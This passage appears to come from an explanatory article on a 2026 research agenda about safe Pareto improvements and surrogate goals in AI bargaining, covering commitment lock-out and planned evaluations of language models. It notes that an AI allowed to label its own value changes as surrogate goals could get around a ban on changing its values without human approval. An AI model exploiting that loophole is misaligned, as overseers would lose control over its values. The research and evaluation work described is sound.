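This condition is harder to check. Bobbesia can read Aliceland's program to see whether its demand depends on who joins. But the second and third policies can have identical programs, so Bobbesia can't tell from the code whether Aliceland's government would have demanded 60 without the SPI. To rule out the second policy, Bobbesia would need to know how Aliceland reached its decision. DiGiovanni lists as open questions whether the condition is necessary at all, and which bargaining decisions developers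 would have to leave to AI systems with surrogate goals to meet it.

### Commitments that rule out later improvements

DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk is largely about how early decisions could prevent AI systems from using SPIs later. He thinks advanced AIs would probably use SPIs by default. But earlier AIs, or the people in charge of them, might make hasty commitments that rule them out, and an AI that is good at other tasks may not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

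In what he calls incentive lock-out, the parties can still use an SPI, but one party has removed another's reason to accept it. Suppose Aliceland irrevocably programs its AI to demand 60 and adopts a surrogate goal only afterwards. Bobbesia may suspect that Aliceland chose 60 because it planned to adopt the goal. Aliceland can no longer remove this suspicion by letting the AI choose again.

The order in which parties commit may also matter. An agent that announces a commitment first may be able to influence what the others commit to. If that influence makes them less willing to accept an SPI, an agent that waits too long could lose the chance to use one. More speculatively, advanced AIs might respond to the beliefs and ways of making decisions behind each other's commitments, as well as to the commitments themselves. An AI that committed early because it expected others to give way might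 then get a different response from one that committed for some other reason.

DiGiovanni hasn't concluded that agents should hurry, and in his agenda he also warns about AIs that lock in incompatible demands before they can see what others have done. The urgency depends partly on questions that are still open. Developers would have to get the timing right if surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, but they could wait if renegotiation works just as well after the parties have set their demands.

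In implementation lock-out, an AI becomes unable to use an SPI even if everyone would accept it. DiGiovanni imagines developers who prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval, a sensible precaution because the AI might develop harmful goals. But if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. The risk depends on who decides whether a change qualifies, since an AI that could classify its own changes as surrogate goals could get around the prohibition. The agenda proposes collecting such examples and, if possible, turning them into a short checklist for developers.

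### Testing whether models would make such commitments

The agenda also plans to test whether current language models endorse commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Other tests would look for models that:

- fail to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable
- misunderstand what an SPI is, even with a definition in front of them
- reject an SPI because of a clear mistake about the other side's incentives
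- express too much confidence about questions on which experts disagree
- commit themselves in a high-stakes situation without looking for alternatives, although they have the time and the tools to do so.

The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that can appoint agents of their own. Later tests might use existing simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, which is based on the board game Diplomacy. The researchers also want to see whether models do better after reading about SPIs.

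Refusing to use an SPI can be the right choice. In the oil example, Bobbesia is right to refuse if it thinks its participation has more than a 41% chance of causing the higher demand. The agenda therefore focuses on unambiguous errors. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a guide to the first stage of this work, gives a rough account of what should count as an unambiguous error. Training models to avoid a broader range of commitments could also do harm, for instance by making them delay commitments that would have supported an SPI.

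These tests are still at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the initial work and a benchmark, still being built, of how well models understand and reason about SPIs. It gives no figures for how often models endorse the commitments in question, and says a staff shortage is holding back progress. In April, DiGiovanni wrote that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial context. This was an informal impression, and newer models may already do better.

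According to the agenda, clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and results from current models may not carry over to future ones. Even a low failure rate could matter if the commitments were irreversible and the same model negotiated for many principals.
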